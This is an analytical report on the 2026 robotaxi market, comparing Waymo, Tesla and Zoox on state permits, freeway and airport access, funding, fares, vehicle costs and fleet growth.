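The DMV has allowed testing with a driver since September 2014 and has been able to issue the other two permits since April 2018, according to PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018). A company can test with a driver on any public road in the state. The DMV approves driverless cars only for specific areas and conditions, such as a top speed, so a company that wants to expand has to ask for approval again.

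Most companies with a California permit can still only test with a driver. In autumn 2026, the California DMV (2026) listed 26 companies that could test with a driver, six that could test without one and four that could deploy.

The DMV tightened its rules on 28 April 2026 (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). A company must now drive 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to deploy ordinary cars. It must also submit a safety case, something Waymo already produced internally.

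Some other new rules address problems San Francisco's power cut exposed. Companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can also close an area to robotaxis, and a company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave, according to the DMV announcement in Sierra Daily News' *California Adopts Nations Most Comprehensive Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*. The DMV can now limit a company's fleet size, locations or speeds without suspending its permit.

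### Where each company stood in California

| | February 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Paid driverless rides in the Bay Area and Los Angeles | Also in San Diego, but no driverless cars on freeways |
| Tesla | Paid rides with a safety driver, under a charter permit | The same |
| Zoox | Free driverless rides in San Francisco for people from a waitlist | The same, plus rides for employees, family and friends in Santa Monica |

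Tesla was still at the first stage. It already held a permit to test with a driver in March 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* (2025). By February 2026 it had not applied to test without a driver. In November it was still missing from the DMV's lists for driverless testing and deployment, but those lists show only issued permits, so Tesla could have had an application pending by then.

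California law prevented Tesla from running driverless taxis in the Bay Area, but Tesla had not applied for approval, so the delay can hardly be blamed on slow regulators. The 50,000-mile requirement would not have been much of an obstacle either. Outsiders counted 168 Tesla cars in the Bay Area in February, and if each drove 50 miles a day, together they would cover that distance in six days.

Miles driven in Tesla's Level 2 cars probably would not count toward a driverless permit, because state law does not treat those cars as autonomous. Tesla could therefore carry passengers for months without getting any closer to a permit, though unlike companies that test autonomous cars, it did not have to report crashes and driver takeovers to the DMV.

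California's regulators slowed Waymo too. The company applied for its last San Francisco permit in December 2022, and the CPUC granted it eight months later, in August 2023. In November 2025 the DMV approved a much larger area for Waymo, including Sacramento, Napa and a zone stretching south to San Diego (Digital Watch, *Waymo wins regulatory green light to expand robotaxi reach in Bay Area*). The CPUC took another nine months, until August 2026, to approve paid rides across that area (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). Waymo was ahead in California partly because it had started the process years earlier.

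Zoox had more reason to complain. Its permit from the CPUC (2025) covered only the driverless pilot programme, which requires free rides. By November 2026 it had a DMV deployment permit and a federal exemption that allowed fares. Its San Francisco rides were still free in September, according to TechSpot's *Zoox is taking on Waymo in San Francisco with free rides*. *Zoox Robotaxi Launches in Santa Monica* (Hall, 2026) reported that in late November San Francisco still had only an early-rider programme, while Las Vegas had paid service. Zoox probably needed only the CPUC's approval to start charging in San Francisco.

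California cities don't issue robotaxi permits, but they can still hinder a company. Santa Monica declared the overnight use of two Waymo charging lots a public nuisance in November 2025, after neighbours complained about beeping, glare and queues of cars. Waymo and the city sued each other. In July 2026 a judge barred overnight work at the lots, and an appeal court suspended that order in September. Zoox, which had tested in Los Angeles since spring 2025, started with a small service in Santa Monica and promised to work with the city.

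### Texas before and after its new law

Texas had much lighter rules. Under a 2017 law, a company could run driverless cars without a permit if the cars were registered and insured, met federal standards, carried a data recorder and could obey traffic laws. Cities could not add their own rules.

Those rules still applied in practice in February 2026. Tesla had about 72 cars in Austin and let at most eight carry passengers without an employee in the car. Texas did not require employees in the rest, but Tesla used them because it was not ready to operate those cars without them.

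The Austin figures give a rough idea of how much California's rules cost Tesla. Suppose California had had the same rules as Texas, and Tesla had removed the employee from the same share of its Bay Area cars:

168 × 8/72 ≈ 19 cars

Tesla would then have had about 27 driverless cars instead of eight, and Waymo would still have had more than 100 times as many. The figure of 27 may be too high, because Tesla was running a small trial and might have divided the same eight cars between two places. Permits therefore explain very little of the gap between the two companies' driverless fleets in February.

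Musk's fear of a clampdown may have made Tesla more cautious, even in Texas. But Waymo faced the same threat, which matters most to a company that doubts its own software.

Texas tightened its rules with Senate Bill 2807, which legislators passed in 2025. Since 28 May 2026, a company has needed authorization from the Texas DMV to run cars commercially without a human driver. The company has to:

- declare that its driving system is Level 4 or 5 and can obey Texas traffic laws;
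- confirm that its cars have a recording device, comply with federal law and are registered and insured;
- confirm that a car can bring itself to a reasonably safe state, such as a stop at the roadside, if its driving system fails;
- give the state a plan that tells first responders how to deal with the cars.

The state can restrict, suspend or revoke an authorization if the cars endanger the public. But the law sets no minimum mileage and requires no driving test, and the company decides which level to declare.

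In February, Tesla told California that FSD (Supervised) was a Level 2 system. By the end of May, it had authorization in Texas for 42 cars that had to be at least Level 4. Both positions can be correct, because an SAE level describes the job a manufacturer gives its system, not how well the system does it.

Tesla had also described its Austin service as autonomous in the same California filing, so its position did not change suddenly. Outsiders do not know how much the software in its driverless cars differs from the version it sells to customers. If the two are very similar, the main difference is that Tesla accepts responsibility for the driving in its driverless cars and leaves it with the customer in the cars it sells. Declaring a car Level 4 helps decide who is to blame after a crash, but it is poor evidence that the car is safe.

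### The same approval in Nevada

Nevada allows a more direct comparison because it approved Tesla and Waymo on the same day. Tesla had held a state testing permit since September 2025 and by early June 2026 had applied to carry passengers, according to IT之家's *特斯拉申请内华达州Robotaxi运营许可* (2026). On 20 August the Nevada Transportation Authority approved both companies for paid driverless rides in the county around Las Vegas. Tesla could run up to 5,000 cars in its first 12 months and Waymo up to 1,000, according to the Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026).

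The day before the vote, Popa reported that Nevada was allowing Tesla only 10 cars, with a speed limit of 45 miles per hour and no airport pickups. The official limit of 5,000 cars is a better guide to how large Tesla's fleet may become, but the approval came with operating conditions, so Tesla may have to start with fewer.

Waymo was serving the Las Vegas airport by 22 October, about nine weeks after the vote. Tesla had not opened there by early December. Even a limit of 10 cars would have let it begin, since it had started driverless rides in Austin with one. The state's main decision no longer prevented Tesla from opening, but the company may have preferred to send its cars elsewhere or may still have had paperwork to finish.

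Permits held Tesla back more later in 2026, when its driverless service was spreading through Texas and Florida but it still had to pay drivers in the Bay Area. Judging by how long Waymo waited, Tesla would probably need at least a year to get through California's remaining permit stages.

### Why freeways matter

A taxi service that avoids freeways can work well in a city centre but poorly across a large metropolitan area. San Francisco and San Jose are about 50 miles apart. The trip takes 50 minutes at an average of 60 miles per hour and two hours at 25. Few passengers would choose the slower ride, and the car could carry several other passengers in the extra 70 minutes.

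Freeways are simpler than city streets in some ways, with no junctions and few pedestrians, but their higher speeds make them dangerous. A car at 65 miles per hour covers 29 metres a second and has nearly seven times as much kinetic energy as it does at 25. With the same firm braking, it needs about 70 metres to stop instead of 10.

When a robotaxi's software can't handle a situation on a city street, the car can usually stop and request help. Stopping in a freeway lane may cause a crash, so the software has to keep driving safely until the car reaches a shoulder or an exit. Roadworks make this harder because cones can close the lane or shoulder the car was going to use.

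### Waymo's freeway service and its suspensions

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026). The service began in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix, at first for riders with early access. In February 2026, neither rival offered driverless freeway rides. Tesla still had no driverless cars on higher-speed routes in July, and Zoox's federal exemption kept its vehicles off freeways.

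Waymo later added Miami and Austin. It had freeway service in five of its 13 areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) puts the total number of areas at 15. The counts probably differ because Waymo still had waitlists in two places at the end of October. By either count, most of its areas never had freeway rides.

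Waymo first suspended its freeway service in May 2026, after several cars drove into freeway construction zones. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reproduces a post in which one passenger wrote that the car went through cones, swerved around large trucks and sped away from the police. Waymo recalled and updated its software and began returning to freeways on 29 July, according to *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026). The service had been off for about ten weeks.

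The repair lasted just over three months. On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from running or testing driverless cars on any California freeway.

The DMV called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo replied, correctly, that the US 101 incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. But people work on foot in the coned-off lanes and rely on traffic staying out. The fact that three cars entered the same closure is also worrying, because it suggests a shared software fault that Waymo's first repair had not fixed.

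Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its other markets, where the California order did not apply, while it reviewed its cars' performance. It planned to keep testing with trained specialists in the cars, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). Waymo was therefore back at the first stage of testing on California's freeways.

The ban has no end date and will stay until Waymo shows the DMV that its cars can detect and respond properly to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The nationwide pause was still in place on 20 November, when Anderson (2026) reported on it in *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S*, and both restrictions appear to have still been in force in early December. By then, freeway rides had been unavailable for roughly a quarter of the time since they opened to the public.

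When Waymo suspended freeway rides, it lost an important advantage but little of its overall lead. It was still giving more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets, more than its total in February, when it also drove on freeways. The suspension probably hurts most on long suburban trips and airport runs, where a slow route makes a robotaxi a poor substitute for a taxi.

### Airports

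Airports have a steady supply of passengers, many with luggage, no car and a long way to go. Driving there is difficult, with crowded kerbs, frequent lane changes and police who hurry cars along. A state permit is also not enough to operate at an airport. In Las Vegas, for example, the state approved an area that included the airport, but each company also needed authorization from the county's aviation department.

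| Airport | Company | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | Waymo | Open before February 2026 |
| San Jose | Waymo | Open before February 2026 |
| San Francisco | Waymo | Began in January 2026, at the rental car centre |
| Las Vegas | Zoox | Began in September 2026 |
| San Antonio | Waymo | Began on 14 October 2026 |
| Las Vegas | Waymo | Began in October 2026 |
| Orlando | Waymo | Tests complete by 9 November 2026; waiting for the airport's approval |

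A robotaxi company can be allowed into an airport and still have limited access, as Waymo did in San Francisco. Passengers who had to meet a Waymo at the rental car centre took a train there from the terminal, while ordinary taxis waited outside the terminal. In San Antonio, Waymo opened its airport service on the same day that it opened its city service to everyone, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026).

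Zoox began serving the Las Vegas airport before Waymo. Williams reported Zoox's launch on 6 September (*Zoox launches first airport robotaxi service in major milestone*, 2026), more than six weeks before McCarthy reported Waymo's (*Waymo Expands Driverless Robotaxi Service to Las Vegas Airport*). Zoox had been carrying passengers in the city for a year by then. The airport is next to the Strip, so Zoox's vehicles did not need a freeway to reach it.

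Local approval can also hold up a company whose cars are ready. Waymo opened to everyone in Orlando in April and said in November that it had finished test runs to and from the airport, but it still needed the airport's permission to carry passengers there, according to WFTV's *Waymo completes test runs at Orlando International Airport* (2026).

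## Fleet size, vehicle cost and capital

Capital alone does not explain Waymo's lead. By February 2026 the company had raised billions of dollars and had by far the most driverless cars. It needed the money for cars, depots and staff, because its fares came nowhere near covering its costs. But Tesla and Amazon could both have afforded to spend as much, and General Motors spent a similar sum on Cruise before closing it. Waymo was also already far ahead when it received its largest investment.

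### Funding

On 2 February 2026 Waymo announced that it had raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion. The valuation includes the new money, so investors priced the existing business at $110 billion. Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026) reported that Alphabet put in $13 billion. Waymo confirmed that Alphabet, its parent, was taking part but did not give the terms. If the report is right, Alphabet supplied about four-fifths of the money and outside investors supplied about $3 billion, less than 3 percent of the valuation they helped set.

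Waymo had last raised money in October 2024, when it closed a $5.6 billion round from Alphabet and others (Heinzl and Ludlow, 2024, *Waymo closes $5.6 billion funding round from Alphabet, others*). That round valued the company at more than $45 billion, according to *Waymo*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra. The valuation nearly tripled in 16 months, while weekly rides roughly doubled from about 200,000 in early 2025.

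Waymo was already giving 400,000 rides a week when it announced the February round, so that money cannot have caused its lead that month. Sacra puts Waymo's total funding at about $27 billion, which means the company had raised about $11 billion before the round. Both figures probably leave out what Google spent on the project before Waymo took outside investment in 2020.

| Company | Money available | Driverless cars in February 2026 |
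|---|---|---|
| Waymo | About $11 billion raised before February, then $16 billion | About 3,000 |
| Tesla | More than $20 billion of investment planned for 2026, across the whole company | 8 at most |
| Zoox | Amazon reportedly paid over $1.2 billion for it in 2020; later funding undisclosed | About 50 |
| Cruise | More than $10 billion from General Motors | None; closed |

Cruise is the most useful comparison because it failed despite similar funding. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on Cruise from 2016 and stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. Waymo had raised about the same amount by the time it built its lead.

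Money was even less of a constraint for Tesla. It ended 2025 with about $44 billion in cash and short-term investments, and its investment budget for 2026 was larger than Waymo's February round. That budget also covered humanoid robots, batteries and AI computing, so nobody outside Tesla knows how much of it went to robotaxis. But another 100 Model Ys for Austin would have cost Tesla only a few million dollars.

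Amazon does not disclose what it spends on Zoox. It planned to invest about $200 billion across its business in 2026, so it could have paid for a much larger fleet if Zoox had been ready to use one.

Alphabet's funding let Waymo run cars with nobody at the wheel for more than eight years before February 2026 without earning enough to support itself. A start-up that depended on impatient investors would probably have run out of money before then. Amazon has given Zoox the same advantage, but only since 2020.

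### The first loan

In October 2026, Waymo borrowed money for the first time, taking a $5 billion loan led by the investment firms Pimco, Blackstone and Sixth Street. It had originally sought a little over $3 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’*.

The lenders charged a high interest rate, reportedly 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark. Those extra points alone cost about $260 million a year, nearly three-quarters of Waymo's estimated annual revenue in February.

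Octus, a credit research firm, reported early in the talks that the loan would be among the largest ever sought by a company with negative EBITDA. Negative EBITDA means Waymo was losing money even before counting interest, tax and the falling value of assets such as its cars.

The loan is a fairly clear example of Waymo's lead helping it raise capital. Lenders do not share in a company's growth as shareholders do, so they care mostly about getting repaid. By October, Waymo could show them a service providing half a million rides a week and a parent company that had funded it for 17 years.

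### Revenue and losses

Waymo does not publish its revenue, but Sacra estimates that it reached an annualized $355 million in February 2026, up from $284 million at the end of 2025 and $125 million at the end of 2024. Annualized revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate.

Dividing the February estimate by the number of rides gives a plausible average fare:

$355 million ÷ (400,000 × 52) ≈ $17 per ride

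The December estimate of $284 million fits less well. Sacra also says that Waymo was giving 450,000 rides a week by then, which would mean only $12 per ride. Waymo is unlikely to have raised its average fare by 40 percent in two months. The $284 million would make more sense as revenue for the whole of 2025, when Waymo gave 15 million rides, or about $19 per ride. So the estimates show that Waymo earned hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but they are too rough to measure its growth from one quarter to the next.

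At $17 to $19 per ride, the 500,000 weekly rides of November 2026 would bring in roughly $440 million to $490 million a year. Sacra gives no newer estimate and cautions that growth in rides does not establish a new revenue figure.

Waymo's costs were far higher. Alphabet reports Waymo's results as part of Other Bets, a group of its younger businesses. The group had an operating loss of about $4.4 billion in 2024 and $7.5 billion in 2025. The 2025 loss includes a one-off $2.1 billion charge for employee compensation, which resulted from a rise in Waymo's valuation. Without the charge, the loss would have been about $5.4 billion.

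Alphabet does not say how much of the loss came from Waymo. If Waymo accounted for only half of the $5.4 billion, it lost $2.7 billion on 15 million rides, or $180 per ride. Most of that would be spending on research and expansion, which does not rise with each ride, so the loss per ride should fall as the service grows. But the loss was much too large to cover by raising fares.

### Fares

Obi, an app that compares ride-hailing prices, collected fares in the San Francisco Bay Area around the end of 2025. Its averages were:

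| Service | Average fare | Person driving or supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | $19.69 | No |
| Uber | $17.47 | Yes |
| Lyft | $15.47 | Yes |
| Tesla | $8.17 | Yes |

Waymo rides cost 13 percent more than Uber and 27 percent more than Lyft, but still attracted plenty of passengers. Tipping accounts for part of this, since a passenger who added 15 percent to an average Uber fare would pay $20.09, slightly more than for a Waymo. Some people also prefer to ride without a stranger in the car. Waymo was losing money even though it charged more than Uber and Lyft.

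Tesla was charging less than its rides cost to provide. A safety driver's wages alone, at about $12.50 per ride, would have exceeded its average fare. This is a reasonable way to attract customers and gather data, but the low fare is a poor guide to what a Tesla ride will cost once the company needs to make a profit.

Sacra reports that Waymo plans to offer rides through its own app in Austin and Atlanta from January 2028, instead of depending on Uber. This would give Waymo more control over pricing and service, but it would have to find its own customers.

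### What the vehicle adds to the cost of a ride

The Economist reported that a Waymo vehicle costs $130,000 to $200,000, while Sacra estimates $80,000 or more, including sensors and computers. Sacra's figure may describe newer equipment, but neither source breaks down its estimate. In October 2024 Elon Musk gave a target price of less than $30,000 for the Cybercab.

A taxi spreads this cost over thousands of rides. At 18 rides a day, a car would give 32,850 rides in five years. The table leaves out charging, cleaning, repairs, insurance and interest.

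| Cost of the vehicle | Cost per ride |
|---|---|
| $30,000 (Musk's target for the Cybercab) | $0.91 |
| $80,000 (Sacra's estimate for a Waymo) | $2.44 |
| $130,000 (The Economist's lower figure) | $3.96 |
| $200,000 (The Economist's higher figure) | $6.09 |

Even the most expensive Waymo would cost only about $5 more per ride than a Cybercab, while an employee in the car adds $12.50. So in February 2026, a Tesla with a monitor was probably more expensive to run than a Waymo, however cheap the Tesla was to build. Tesla's lower vehicle cost becomes an advantage only when its cars run without an employee inside.

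After that it could matter a lot. A saving of $2 to $5 on a $17 fare is enough to undercut a rival or turn a loss into a profit. The saving would be smaller if the Cybercab wore out sooner or gave fewer rides, and a two-seat car cannot carry groups of more than two.

Waymo could afford its expensive cars in February. At $200,000 each, its fleet of 3,000 would have cost $600 million, about 5 percent of the $11 billion it had raised before that month. The cars were a small part of what Waymo spent to put driverless taxis on the road.

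### Where the cars come from

Waymo buys its vehicles from carmakers and installs its own sensors and computers at a factory in Mesa, Arizona. This saved it from building a car company, but it depends on the carmakers' production plans and on trade policy.

Most of Waymo's cars were Jaguar I-PACEs, a model that Jaguar has stopped making. In May 2025, when it had about 1,500 cars, Waymo said it would equip about 2,000 more Jaguars through 2026. That would bring the total to roughly 3,500, so further growth had to come mainly from another vehicle.

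The replacement is the Ojai, an electric van built by Zeekr, a brand of the Chinese carmaker Geely. It has sliding doors, a flat floor and Waymo's sixth-generation equipment. Sacra reports that the van is available to all public riders in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, and that Waymo is expanding production in Mesa towards tens of thousands of vehicles a year.

Buying from China exposes Waymo to two policies:

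- Since September 2024 the United States has charged a 100 percent tariff on Chinese electric cars. If a van without Waymo's equipment were worth $30,000 at the border, the tariff would add another $30,000. Over five years of taxi work, that is about 91 cents a ride.
- A rule that the Commerce Department issued in January 2025 restricts Chinese technology in cars that connect to outside networks. It bans Chinese-linked connection and self-driving software from model year 2027 and connection hardware from model year 2030. It also restricts sales of connected cars by manufacturers under Chinese control.

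In response to the technology rule, Waymo says that Zeekr supplies a base vehicle and that Waymo adds the driving system and the connections in Arizona. That addresses the concern about Chinese software driving Americans. But the rule also covers who makes the vehicle, so Waymo depends on how the government applies it to later model years. The tariff would only raise the Ojai's price, while an unfavourable ruling could cut off the supply.

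Waymo could instead use Ioniq 5s, which Hyundai agreed in 2024 to supply from its factory in Georgia. Those cars would avoid both problems, but Waymo would have to adapt its system to another model and test it.

Tesla builds its own cars in the United States, so it has no such supplier to lose. It plans to stop making the Cybertruck, its pickup, at its Texas factory by late summer 2027 to make room for the Cybercab, according to IT之家. It also announced a €3 billion investment in its Berlin factory, including a plant that is due to open in 2029 and could build up to a million Cybercabs a year. At that rate, Tesla could build 20,000 in about a week, but finding enough cities and passengers for them would be harder.

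Zoox opened a factory in Hayward, California, in June 2025 and said it could eventually build 10,000 vehicles a year there. That is four times what its federal exemption allows. Zoox had only about 50 vehicles in February 2026, eight months after the opening, so the factory's size was not limiting its fleet at that point.

### Waymo's plan for 20,000 cars

By mid-October 2026 Waymo had 4,000 cars. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the plan, that Waymo planned to use some of its $5 billion loan to reach 20,000 by the end of 2027. *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (Claims Journal, 2026) adds a target of 8,000 by the end of 2026.

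The loan is large enough to buy 16,000 more cars even at $200,000 each, a total of $3.2 billion. Waymo would also need places to park and charge them, and its legal fight with Santa Monica over two charging lots shows that neighbours may object.

Waymo's target of 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 looks unrealistic. It added about 1,000 cars between 17 February and 19 October, or four a day, and from then would have to add 55 a day to reach the target. Growth had also slowed sharply. Waymo's June recall covered about 3,900 vehicles, and Sacra still put the fleet at about 4,000 on 4 November. Both numbers are approximate, and Waymo may have retired some older cars, but they are consistent with Waymo running out of Jaguars before it had enough Ojais to replace them.

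### The Texas registry

Both companies' fleets became much easier to track when Texas's new authorization law took effect on 28 May 2026. The state publishes a list of vehicles that companies may operate there without a driver.

| Date in 2026 | Waymo | Tesla | Cybercabs in Tesla's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 577 | 42 | 0 |
| 1 September | No figure | About 314 | 45 |
| 10 November | 1,297 | 1,302 | 573 |
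| 17 November, before a new batch | 1,321 | 1,306 | 573 |
| 17 November, after it | 1,321 | 1,507 | 773 |
| 4 December | No figure | 1,958 | No figure |

Tesla's total grew almost 47-fold in just over six months, doubling about every five weeks. Waymo's total slightly more than doubled by mid-November. Tesla overtook Waymo on 10 November, lost the lead for a few days and regained it on 17 November, when it registered 200 Cybercabs and one Model Y in a single afternoon.

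Tesla's high numbers count cars with permission to operate, not cars carrying passengers. IT之家 points out that the registry does not record where a car will work or whether it has started. A company can register a large batch of cars as soon as they leave the factory, then put them into service weeks later or leave them parked.

Several comparisons suggest that many registered cars were not yet working:

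- Tesla had 1,107 Cybercabs on the list by late November, but riders had logged only 518 of them, according to Hale (2026), in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*. Riders will have missed some, especially among the 285 that Tesla had registered on 26 November.
- Robotaxi Tracker counted just over 1,300 Teslas in early December. That figure covers the company's whole fleet, including the Bay Area, yet Texas alone had 1,958 on its list.
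- When Tesla registered its 200 Cybercabs on 17 November, the public could ride in that model only in Austin. A video had just shown more than 50 of them in a Dallas car park. By 2 December Cybercabs were operating in both cities, as Kothari reported.

In September, 车圈内参's *特斯拉将Cybercab纳入Robotaxi运营体系，登记45辆* (2026), a Chinese report on the first 45 Cybercabs, similarly cautioned that registration did not mean all of them were giving paid rides. Tesla opened the Cybercab service in Austin two days later. The Associated Press' *Tesla launches steering-wheel-free Cybercabs in Austin* (2026) said it was unclear how soon Musk intended to expand it.

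Not all of the 1,321 cars Waymo had registered in Texas were busy. Of these, 874 were Jaguars and 447 were Ojais, although Ojai rides were open to the general public only in California and Arizona. If every registered car had given 18 rides a day, Waymo would have given about 166,000 rides a week in Texas. It gave just over half a million a week nationally, about 357,000 of them in California, which left roughly 145,000 for Texas, Phoenix, Atlanta, Miami and everywhere else combined.

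PC Press' *Waymo dominira registracijama vozila* (2026) reports that the first registry count also included 317 cars from Avride, a much smaller company. In that count, Avride was far ahead of Tesla in Texas.

### Miles as a check on the registry

Driverless miles better show how much a fleet is used. Tesla's cars drove 558,000 driverless miles across all its cities in the week ending 18 October, compared with Waymo's spring average of 3.90 million. Waymo drove more in each of Phoenix, the Bay Area and Los Angeles than Tesla did across its whole network, according to Lambert.

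If Waymo had about 3,900 cars in spring, each drove roughly 1,000 miles a week. At that rate, about 560 Waymo cars would cover the miles Tesla drove in its best week. Three weeks later, Tesla had 1,302 cars on the Texas list alone. Some of the difference comes from cars added after 18 October, but the difference is also what one would expect if Tesla was registering cars well before using them fully.

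But Tesla was growing much faster than Waymo. Its Austin mileage rose by 30 percent in that week. On 2 December it announced a total of 10 million autonomous miles. If all of them were driverless, Tesla averaged 1.1 million a week from 21 October, more than a quarter of Waymo's spring average. That is an upper estimate, because the total may include supervised driving.

Miles are also a flawed measure, because a robotaxi can drive all day without picking anyone up. Tesla does not publish its number of driverless rides, so outsiders cannot tell how many of its miles were driven with a passenger.

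### Trips per car

Dividing Waymo's rides by its cars shows how intensively it used them. The result for February depends heavily on which fleet count one chooses:

| Rides a week | Cars | Rides per car per day |
|---|---|---|
| 400,000 (February 2026) | 2,500 (November 2025) | 23 |
| 400,000 (February 2026) | 3,000 (February 2026) | 19 |
| 500,000 (November 2026) | 4,000 (November 2026) | 18 |

Waymo's daily rides per car fell only from 19 to 18 during 2026, a difference within the error of such round figures. A calculation that starts from 2,500 cars suggests a drop of more than a fifth, but it divides February's rides by November's fleet. Waymo gave both ride totals as minimums ("more than"), and Sacra's figure of 450,000 rides a week in December 2025 would make the February rate higher than 19.

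The averages also include cars that were charging, under repair or testing in a city where service had not yet started, so a car working a full day in San Francisco probably gave many more than 18 rides.

More precise figures are available for California, where companies report their rides to the Public Utilities Commission. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, compared the second and third quarters:

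| Waymo in California | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rides | About 4.2 million | 4.08 million |
| Miles driven | About 28 million | 33.3 million |
| Share of miles with no rider | 41.1% | 47.9% |
| Average trip with a passenger | 3.93 miles | 4.25 miles |

Waymo drove 18 percent more miles but gave 3 percent fewer rides. Miles driven with no ride assigned rose by 50 percent. That figure excludes the unavoidable empty miles a taxi drives to reach its next passenger.

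Hubbard offers three possible reasons. Waymo may have added cars faster than passengers, been preparing to serve new areas, or spread its cars out badly while freeway service returned. The first seems likely for July and August, when rides dipped. It is less convincing for September, when Waymo set a record of 1.53 million rides in the state, 50 percent more than a year earlier.

Empty miles also take up staff time. Waymo's cars stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times in California during the quarter, or about once every 206 miles. That rate had not changed since spring, so a car driving without a passenger still needs help about as often as before.

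These figures weaken the idea that Waymo needed only more cars to grow. In its largest market, its cars already drove nearly half their miles without passengers. More cars could still shorten waits at busy hours, and new cities need cars of their own, but another thousand in San Francisco would not automatically bring another 125,000 rides a week.

### The target of one million rides a week

Waymo aimed for one million paid rides a week by the end of 2026. It was giving more than 400,000 a week in February and more than 500,000 in November, so in over eight months it had achieved about a sixth of the increase it needed.

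The target implies a fleet size. At November's rate, each car gave 125 rides a week:

1,000,000 ÷ 125 = 8,000 cars

This matches the number of cars Waymo reportedly wanted by the end of the year, so the two targets were probably part of one plan. With only 4,000 cars, each would have to give 36 rides a day, twice as many as in November. Waymo's cars could not do that without far more demand late at night and much less empty driving.

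To meet its target, Waymo needed rides to double between 4 November and New Year's Eve, which meant growth of about 9 percent a week. Rides had grown by about 0.6 percent a week since February. On 11 November, Waymo also stopped its freeway rides, which made long trips less attractive. It was almost certain to miss the target by a wide margin.

Waymo's growth had been uneven. In California, which still provided about 70 percent of its national total, weekly rides rose by only 8 percent between April's peak and September. Waymo had started service in many new cities during 2026, but most were too small or too recent to add much.

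If Waymo kept growing at its average rate between February and November, it would reach one million weekly rides around the end of 2028. It could get there about a year sooner if it added 16,000 cars by the end of 2027 and kept them reasonably busy. At November's number of rides per car, a fleet of 20,000 would give 2.5 million rides a week, so Waymo could reach one million even if each car gave fewer than half as many rides as it did in 2026.
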